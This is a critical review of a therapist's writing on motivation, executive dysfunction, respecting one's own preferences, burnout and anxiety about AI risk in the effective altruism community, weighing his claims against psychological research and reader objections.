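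Gavin and Damon's survey got 74 responses. They reported that it confirmed a weakened version of the hunch, but admitted that they should have asked about procrastination separately. Because they had sought out struggling students, the survey also couldn't show how common the problem was. It did show demand for accountability partners, so they began pairing people up, with "no particular evidence base" beyond its making sense. They also considered booking about ten sessions of outside help for each student, at roughly $600 per student, so that the student's executive dysfunction couldn't get in the way of making the booking.

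Sasi interviewed people who had left college and done well. One had found the courses "distasteful" and "counter to dignity" rather than hard. He changed colleges, found better material free online, and left to work on his own projects. Another said the decision would have been far easier if he had known that he could realistically teach himself. A woman who had studied physics said her goal had been to get into a prestigious university and show how clever she was, and that she had no goal once she was there. She is glad she left when she did but still has regrets, and may go back.

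These stories fit Sasi's view that a failure to work can be a sign of being on the wrong path. One reader wrote that they had instead pushed through a master's degree in a field that didn't suit them, and had come to think this was a mistake. But Sasi chose to interview people who had left university and done well, so a student can't use the interviews to judge how leaving is likely to turn out. He and Leech listed among the project's risks that they might nudge someone into leaving university who should have stayed.

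In the comments on the launch post, a reader named Chana objected to the claim that executive dysfunction could be a signal from one or more of a person's "parts", because she thought it took a contested model of the mind for granted. A therapist friend had told her that IFS done badly could be extremely harmful, and someone from CFAR considered thinking of oneself in parts to be one of the more dangerous things CFAR taught. She was also wary of "dissolving shoulds", because she saw moral obligation as a beautiful and central part of effective altruism.

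Sasi replied that he had meant "parts" only as a way to talk about inner conflict, and that the line meant a person wasn't fully convinced. Leech called parts a useful metaphor and thought the risk was no greater than in ordinary psychodynamic therapy. Sasi also said that a "should" comes from outside, even when a person has absorbed it, while a moral obligation comes from within and remains after the kind of questioning that makes a "should" go away. Chana accepted the point about parts, and the post now has a note saying that these ideas are not consensus views and don't work for everyone.

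The reply applies better to that one sentence than to the series, where Sasi recommends IFS by name for managing emotions. His distinction between obligations and "shoulds" is also hard to apply. Someone who started giving to charity because of their friends, and now believes in it, might have trouble telling which they feel.

Sasi says Off Road has since become part of Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that runs eight-week online courses in CBT and IFS for effective altruists, in groups led by trained laypeople. *Rethink Wellbeing*, its page on the EA Forum, says it had supported over 200 people by October 2024. It also claims that participants in the 2024 CBT course gained the equivalent of eight working hours a week, a remarkable figure given that it comes from self-assessments by people who chose to join, perhaps at a low point. The courses serve a broader group than Off Road, which was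 meant for students, though Rengin Isik Akin, a programme manager at Rethink Wellbeing, looked for two or three universities to host a student pilot in 2026. In *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*, she said the CBT course had brought improvements similar to those of individual therapy.

### How well the model holds up

Sasi's eight functions are one convenient way of dividing things up. Most researchers group executive functions under working memory, cognitive flexibility and the ability to resist impulses, according to TTAC ODU's *Understanding Executive Functions*, a guide for teachers, though some lists run to eleven or more. The three-way division owes much to Akira Miyake and colleagues, who gave 137 students a set of laboratory tasks in 2000 and found the abilities related but separable. Others doubt that they can be separated. *The Construct Formerly Known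 as Executive Function*, a newsletter essay, describes their view that executive skills depend on the particular goal and on a person's feelings and surroundings. That fits Sasi's claim that people get stuck at different points on different tasks, but it gives less support to the idea of distinct steps. Sasi himself calls the three functions that deal with noticing and feelings only vaguely sequential, and Nadia needs working memory even to make a plan.

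Research on procrastination supports his central claim more directly. Piers Steel's 2007 meta-analysis found that people procrastinate more when a task is unpleasant and when they doubt they can do it. Fuschia Sirois and Timothy Pychyl argued in 2013 that procrastinators improve their mood in the short term but leave their later selves worse off, which is close to Sasi's vacuum. There is also some evidence on steps that are hard to imagine. Sean McCrea and colleagues reported in 2008 that people returned a questionnaire sooner if they had been led to think about the task concretely. Steel also found that people put things off more when the reward is far in the future. Sasi says less about this and leaves why deadlines work for another post.

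One of his own examples doesn't fit the claim well. Someone told him they needed to charge their phone but couldn't bring themselves to move to get the charger, which was within reach. That step is easy to picture and doesn't hurt. When a reader asked why he included the example, Sasi said that with a step this simple, it is useful to picture the good that each following step would bring. He says elsewhere that people who feel numb will struggle to start anything, because nothing they imagine moves them. This is plausible and may describe depression well, but it is a different explanation from difficulty or pain.

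Sasi is right that the evidence on training working memory is discouraging. He found some studies in which it helped stroke patients with aphasia (a loss of language) or children with cerebral palsy. People with no such diagnosis got better at the exercises they practised but didn't reliably improve at anything else. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reached much the same conclusion in 2016 after pooling 87 publications. Sasi does confuse the two main kinds of aphasia, attributing the fluent "word salad" of Wernicke's to damage in Broca's area, but his model doesn't depend on this.

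He replies that if his model is right, training one function should do little for people who are stuck on another. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose training gave one person in eight a large benefit of 0.8 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest. The average gain would be 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If researchers could enroll only the people who would benefit, about 25 in each group would be enough.

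The same reply can explain away any failure. If Nadia trains her working memory and still doesn't write, Sasi can say that something else was blocking her, or that she never really wanted to. He does ask to hear from people who believe working memory is their bottleneck and who improved it without getting more done, and such cases would count against him. To test this properly, researchers would have to record each person's bottleneck in advance, then randomly assign half of them to get help with that function and half to get help with a different one. If Sasi's model is right, the first half should do clearly better. He reports no such trial, and nearly all the matching predictions in Project MATCH failed, which is a reason not to assume the result.

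Sasi says he leaves medication out of the series because it is outside his expertise. That is proper for a therapist who can't prescribe, but the omission matters for anyone using the series as a guide. Cleveland Clinic's *Executive Dysfunction* (2022) describes the problem as common in ADHD and says that medication, psychotherapy or both may help, depending on the cause. Off Road's respondents listed Ritalin, Adderall and antidepressants among the things that had helped them. A student with undiagnosed ADHD could work through all eight functions, conclude that they don't really want their degree, and leave without having seen a doctor.

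## Preferences, self-criticism, burnout and fear about AI

Sasi's model of motivation starts with whether a person really wants to do something, but he has met many people who distrust their own answer because someone they regard as more rational has told them they want the wrong things. He wrote *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* for them.

### The argument about preferences

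Sasi defines rationality as pursuing one's goals effectively, whatever those goals are. So he thinks that before critics call someone irrational, they have to show that they understand the person's goals and have information the person lacks which suggests that the person's actions won't achieve them.

In Sasi's main example, Ash and Bryce are going home after dinner when Ash sees an ice cream shop and wants to stop. Bryce objects that people only like ice cream because they evolved to like sugar and dairy, that it could make Ash fatter, poorer and shorter-lived, and that the money could buy malaria nets. Ash accepts all this and still wants ice cream, which Bryce calls stupid. Sasi expects most readers to find this rude, but he thinks a rationalist who was called "irrational" instead would start to doubt themselves. Bryce hasn't shown that Ash's desire is stupid or irrational, because none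 of the facts changed Ash's mind and Bryce never asked how much Ash cares about a slightly longer life compared with a pleasant evening.

Sasi describes wants as complex predictions of pleasure and pain that a person either feels or doesn't feel, much like hunger or heat. He concludes that wants can't be false, though the beliefs and plans that come with them can be wrong. For example, he sees nothing irrational in someone wanting their partner to wash the dishes sometimes, even if the partner earns five times as much. But if they insist that a partner who won't wash dishes doesn't love them, that is a belief, and it may be wrong. If they then issue an ultimatum that ends a relationship they wanted to keep, they have defeated their own goals.

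David Hume argued much the same in 1739. He thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false judgement or led someone to choose means that wouldn't work, and even then he blamed the judgement, not the passion.

Sasi adds that people don't owe anyone an explanation of what they want. He considers "because I don't want to" a sufficient reason to refuse something, although others may think less of the person who refuses or stop cooperating with them.

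He wants readers to recognise when someone uses words like "logic" and "rational" to shame them out of a preference, often in favour of the speaker's own. Bryce later demands a reason for wanting ice cream, rejects the one Ash gives, and proposes to "look at this logically". In a worse case, one partner insists that only their own friends are rational enough to settle a dispute. Sasi suggests imagining that a friend's job is to rule on whether chocolate is better than vanilla. If that sounds absurd, the couple probably disagree about preferences rather than facts, and no arbiter can tell them who is right. He also considers it a serious warning sign when a group discourages its members from talking to outsiders.

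### What readers objected to

Daystar Eld also posted the essay on the EA Forum, where a reader named Joseph Lemien called the advice balanced and grounded. LessWrong readers raised more objections, mostly about whether anyone can separate wants from beliefs so neatly.

Suppose Ash wants the ice cream because a sign says it is low in sugar, and the sign is wrong. Bryce can point this out, and Ash may stop wanting it. Sasi allows for this in a footnote, saying that the beliefs behind a want may be false but the want itself "just is what it is". This is Hume's answer. The critic gives up very little by accepting it, because they can still correct the belief.

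Smoking is a harder case. One reader argued that a craving for a cigarette already contains the prediction that smoking it will be good, which contradicts what the smoker knows. Another replied that smokers are usually right to expect a cigarette to feel good for the next few minutes, and also right to expect that they will regret it later. If so, there may be no false belief to correct, and the smoker has to decide how much weight to give the later years.

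A third reader thought wants could be irrational when they conflict. People who procrastinate often want to put off their work and also want not to want that. This reader said that the first desire defeats the person's own aims, and that desires can be inconsistent with each other just as beliefs can. Suppose Ash would pay $5 for vanilla and $3 for chocolate, but $6 for a surprise scoop that will be one or the other. Unless Ash enjoys surprises, this makes no sense, because the surprise can't be worth more than the flavour Ash prefers.

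Sasi answers that "inconsistent preferences" are a problem only for someone who expects all the parts of a person to agree. That works for urges, since Ash can feel drawn to both the ice cream and a longer life without making any mistake. It works less well for what economists call preferences, which are rankings of the options after a person has taken everything into account. Sasi uses "preferences" for both. He also discusses someone who tries several solutions, listens to arguments, and decides not to stay with a partner who never washes dishes. That decision depends on reasoning, which a friend can reasonably criticise.

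Readers also pointed out that people can change what they want. One described acquired tastes and warned that people who keep consuming rubbish may come to enjoy it. This reader thought the point undermined Sasi's appeal to the orthogonality thesis, an idea from AI theory that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Another reader avoids stopping for ice cream even once after moving to a new city, because the first visit makes dozens more likely. If clever, careful people cultivate useful tastes in this way, their preferences are some evidence of how they think. Sasi agreed that wants change and edited the essay to make this clearer, but he maintained that nobody enjoying a pizza can simply decide not to like the taste.

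A reader replaced the ice cream with methamphetamine, which made Bryce look like a good friend. Sasi answered that the reasons not to take meth are much stronger, and that Ash would be much more irrational to take it after hearing them, but that wanting it is a separate matter. He also said that it is never wrong to have a preference or express one. A reader called xpym mentioned sadists and paedophiles, and suggested calling it "ill-advised" for them to make their desires widely known. Sasi agreed that this was more accurate. By then they mostly disagreed about wording, since nobody wanted to excuse harmful acts.

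The most practical question was what to tell a 13-year-old who has stopped doing schoolwork because they don't like it. Sasi would start by agreeing that school is often boring. Then he would ask what the child thinks school is for and what would happen if they stopped, and tell true stories about people who left, including what their days were like. He says an adult who gets pushy has started trying to win. Another reader recalled refusing schoolwork at 15. His father threatened to keep him in school by force and said he would have to see psychiatrists to find out what was wrong. The reader then explained that his school had moved its start from 8:10 to 7:40, and he couldn't fall asleep early enough to cope. Sasi's questions might have uncovered this, but telling the boy he was being irrational would not have.

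One reader asked for about half a dozen real cases. Sasi said that he had encountered all his examples or heard of them from others, but they are brief and give only one side. Another reader explained that someone who loves discussing how minds work may question a partner's choices out of curiosity and see no harm in it, while the partner feels that they must justify everything they enjoy. This reader suggested asking whether the partner likes such conversations, and questioning one's own preferences just as often.

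### Harsh honesty and self-criticism

Later in the essay, Bryce defends comments about Ash's weight as "just being honest." Sasi thinks honesty is a virtue, and he doesn't blame someone for upsetting a person who asked for a frank opinion. But he doesn't excuse people who keep volunteering painful remarks after being asked to stop. He also rejects the idea that a remark must be true because it hurts, since a friend's false accusation can hurt because the friend has misunderstood.

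Many people treat themselves the way Bryce treats Ash, and effective altruists can find many reasons to do so. *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (Rodriguez, Moore and Harris, 2023) is an interview with a clinical psychologist who works mainly with people trying to do good through their careers. Boettcher says they are used to asking how a project could be better and whether to drop it, and they easily start asking the same questions about themselves. She herself struggles with the belief that having any energy left at the end of the day is a moral error.

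She answers that belief on practical grounds, saying that someone who spends every spare bit of energy on doing good is always close to exhaustion, which is unpleasant and may lead to burnout and a long break. She advises clients to keep their standards but be kind to themselves while trying to meet them, and not to confuse their performance with their worth. Her point that people can fall short of a goal they want without being worthless differs a little from Sasi's argument that their wants need no defence.

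Boettcher also says that self-compassion improves performance more than self-criticism does. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2012 Juliana Breines and Serena Chen found that students who had done badly on a test studied longer for the next one if the researchers had encouraged them to be kind to themselves about it. But a few more minutes of study in a laboratory may not tell us much about years of demanding work.

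### Burnout and heroic responsibility

Sasi thinks most burnout comes from having more responsibility than power, rather than from overwork alone. A boss may hold people responsible for results they can't control, or people may hold themselves responsible. Their efforts then seem to achieve nothing, and they gradually lose motivation and hope.

Heroic responsibility is the rationalist idea of acting as though nobody else will make sure that things go well. Sasi likes it, especially for problems close to home. A person who takes responsibility for a shared kitchen that is always filthy can clean it, draw up a rota or move out. But taking responsibility for the survival of humanity gives them an enormous duty with hardly any power to fulfil it. Many people who matter to the outcome won't cooperate, however well one person acts.

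Logan Strohl's *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023) instead attributes burnout to spending years serving the values people think they should have while neglecting the ones they do have. Strohl imagines someone who cares about beauty, novelty and excitement as well as other people's wellbeing. After learning that everyone might die in a catastrophe, this person changes career, friends and hobbies, and gives up designing computer games because it doesn't save the world. The new life gives them little of what used to motivate them. Eventually they can barely act, even with a free day and nobody watching.

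A comment on *My Model Of EA Burnout* gives the responsibility and power account in words very close to Sasi's. Strohl then noted in the post that the model was incomplete, but worried about losing what is good in heroic responsibility. The commenter agreed that there was much good in it, because people can do more than society teaches them to believe, and some large problems will go unsolved unless somebody gives much of their life to them. But the commenter warned against taking on causes out of social pressure, and pointed out that many would-be heroes accomplish nothing and are never heard of. The commenter added that the idea is most likely to break people who haven't accepted failure as a normal part of learning.

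Research on work supports part of this. Robert Karasek reported in 1979 that American and Swedish workers had the most exhaustion and depression when their jobs combined heavy demands with little say over how to meet them. Jan Häusser and colleagues reviewed 83 later studies in 2010. They found good evidence that heavy demands and low control are each associated with worse wellbeing, but much weaker evidence that control protects people against heavy demands. So having more power may help someone who takes on a huge responsibility, but the responsibility may still harm them.

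Karasek's "control" is also narrower than Sasi's "power". An AI safety researcher may choose her own hours, methods and projects, and so have plenty of control in Karasek's sense, but still have almost no influence over whether AI turns out well. Sasi's account predicts that she is in danger if she feels responsible for that outcome. Studies of job control can't test this prediction.

Other research suggests that he and Strohl have each described one cause among several. University of Minnesota Extension summarises the work of the psychologist Christina Maslach, who describes burnout as exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of being unable to make a difference. SHRM's *How to Design Jobs to Limit Employee Burnout* lists six areas in which a job can fit a person badly: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Sasi's account is mainly about control, and Strohl's is about values.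 Cate Hall's *Burnout is breaking a sacred pact* is closest to reward. Hall compares the mind to a rider on an elephant that stops cooperating when the rider keeps demanding effort without giving it the reward it expects. Maslach puts most of the blame on the workplace. Someone who is responsible for a project but doesn't control its budget needs authority more than a new way of thinking.

None of these accounts fully explains why people stay. *You're not burning out because you're tired*, a first-person account by an effective altruist, describes two years in a job that kept getting slightly better and then worse, until one day the writer came into the office and couldn't work. The writer says that advice to take holidays misses the point, because people who could easily take them probably wouldn't be burning out. In the writer's view, people who burn out depend on the work for their sense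 of who they are, and believe the organisation would collapse without them. One suggestion is to ask a manager or the board to plan for one's departure. This fits Sasi's account well, since it reduces a person's responsibility when they can't get more power.

### Fear about AI

Sasi thinks the world is politically, technically, economically and militarily unprepared for AI, and that it has no plan for making an AI more intelligent than people share human aims, so he doesn't comfort people by telling them that AI is safe. It matters little to him whether the danger is five years away or a hundred, because somebody will have to solve the problem either way. He has looked for good counterarguments and mostly found wishful thinking. But he says that he isn't a technical person and that he got his view of how AI could end the world largely from other people. His agreement may help frightened clients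 feel that he takes them seriously, but it shouldn't make them more confident that they are right.

If someone has slept badly since reading a forecast of an AI catastrophe, Sasi would first want to know whether the fear is causing their distress or adding to an older problem. If they lay awake over exams at 16 and over climate change at 19, good news about AI might only move their worry to another subject. Sasi once met a young man who wanted to study pure mathematics but felt he ought to hand out pamphlets about climate change. Sasi suspects that many people distressed about AI would be just as distressed about the climate if they had never come across effective altruism. This is hard to check in any one case, and an anxious person can also be right about a danger.

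Next, Tom would separate what he can affect from what he can't. He might be able to learn some of the technical work, help explain the risks to the public, or go into politics, but he can't make rival companies and governments cooperate. Sasi warns that useful work on AI will feel like work and not like saving the world.

For the rest he recommends grief, which he thinks people can go through before a loss as well as after it. Tom might let himself be sad that he may never have children or grow old, without deciding how likely that is. Sasi says he went through something similar. He reminded himself that he could always have died before finishing his work, though he finds the possibility of everyone else dying worse. He also recommends two LessWrong essays, Duncan Sabien's "A Way to Be Okay" and Gretta Duleba's "Another Way to Be Okay".

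Finally, Tom could take on responsibility gradually, starting with problems near him and adding more as he finds he has the skills and friends to handle them. Sasi has seen people jump straight to doing everything they can to save the world, and says it doesn't go well. He points out that most leading effective altruists have or want children and live fairly normal lives. They are a biased sample, though, because people who burned out early are unlikely to be running organisations.

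The advice resembles a tested treatment for chronic worry. Michel Dugas and his colleagues have patients separate worries about current problems, which they can work on, from worries about things that may never happen. For the second kind, patients repeatedly imagine the feared event in detail until it frightens them less. Trials have found the whole treatment better than a waiting list. But it takes many sessions with a therapist, and most patients worry about ordinary things such as health and money. It isn't clear that it would work as well for Tom, whose fear some experts share.

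### Advice from someone who rarely suffers

In Chris Lakin's *What is it like to be psychologically healthy?*, Sasi estimates that he suffers for about five minutes in an average week. He reports no prolonged inner conflict and finds self-loathing a "weird concept". He rates his neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, sad or angry) at basically zero, and remembers only one time he came close to depression. He doesn't attribute any of this to an easy childhood. He also sees some disadvantages. Because he doesn't stay angry, he had to learn to set clear boundaries with people who treated him badly, and he sometimes fails to prevent problems that a more anxious person would have noticed.

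Sasi calls himself psychologically unusual and says he is good at not worrying about things he can't control. So when he tells others to separate what they control from what they don't, he is recommending something that comes easily to him. A therapist can treat a problem he hasn't had, and Sasi has spent many years with clients who suffer far more than he does. Even so, Tom may list what he can and can't control, agree with every line, and still be too worried to sleep.

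Shame makes it harder again, because a very self-critical person who is told to stop judging their wants may judge themselves for failing to stop. Paul Gilbert and colleagues found in 2011 that more self-critical people tended to be more afraid of treating themselves with compassion. Some feel that they don't deserve it, or that they will fall apart without the criticism. Sasi does say that insecurity and fear need slow exploration and that he has never seen force dissolve them. That is good advice, but he can't explore those feelings with a reader through a blog post.

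Depression is a problem for Sasi's respect for wants. Depressed people often don't want to see friends or leave the house, partly because they expect to enjoy nothing. Behavioural activation treats depression by having them plan such activities and do them before they feel like it. In a 2016 study of 440 depressed adults, David Richards and colleagues found it about as effective as CBT. Sasi could reply that these patients also want to get better and are acting on that want. But a depressed person who took him to mean that they should do only what feels appealing would probably stay at home.

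Boettcher reports being drawn to the same thoughts she treats, and she still advises accepting hard facts, keeping some energy in reserve and being kind to oneself. So people who are self-critical themselves can find advice like Sasi's worth following, though it seems to take them more effort. Boettcher describes having to notice the thought that she could do more, acknowledge it and set it aside again each time she looks at her calendar.
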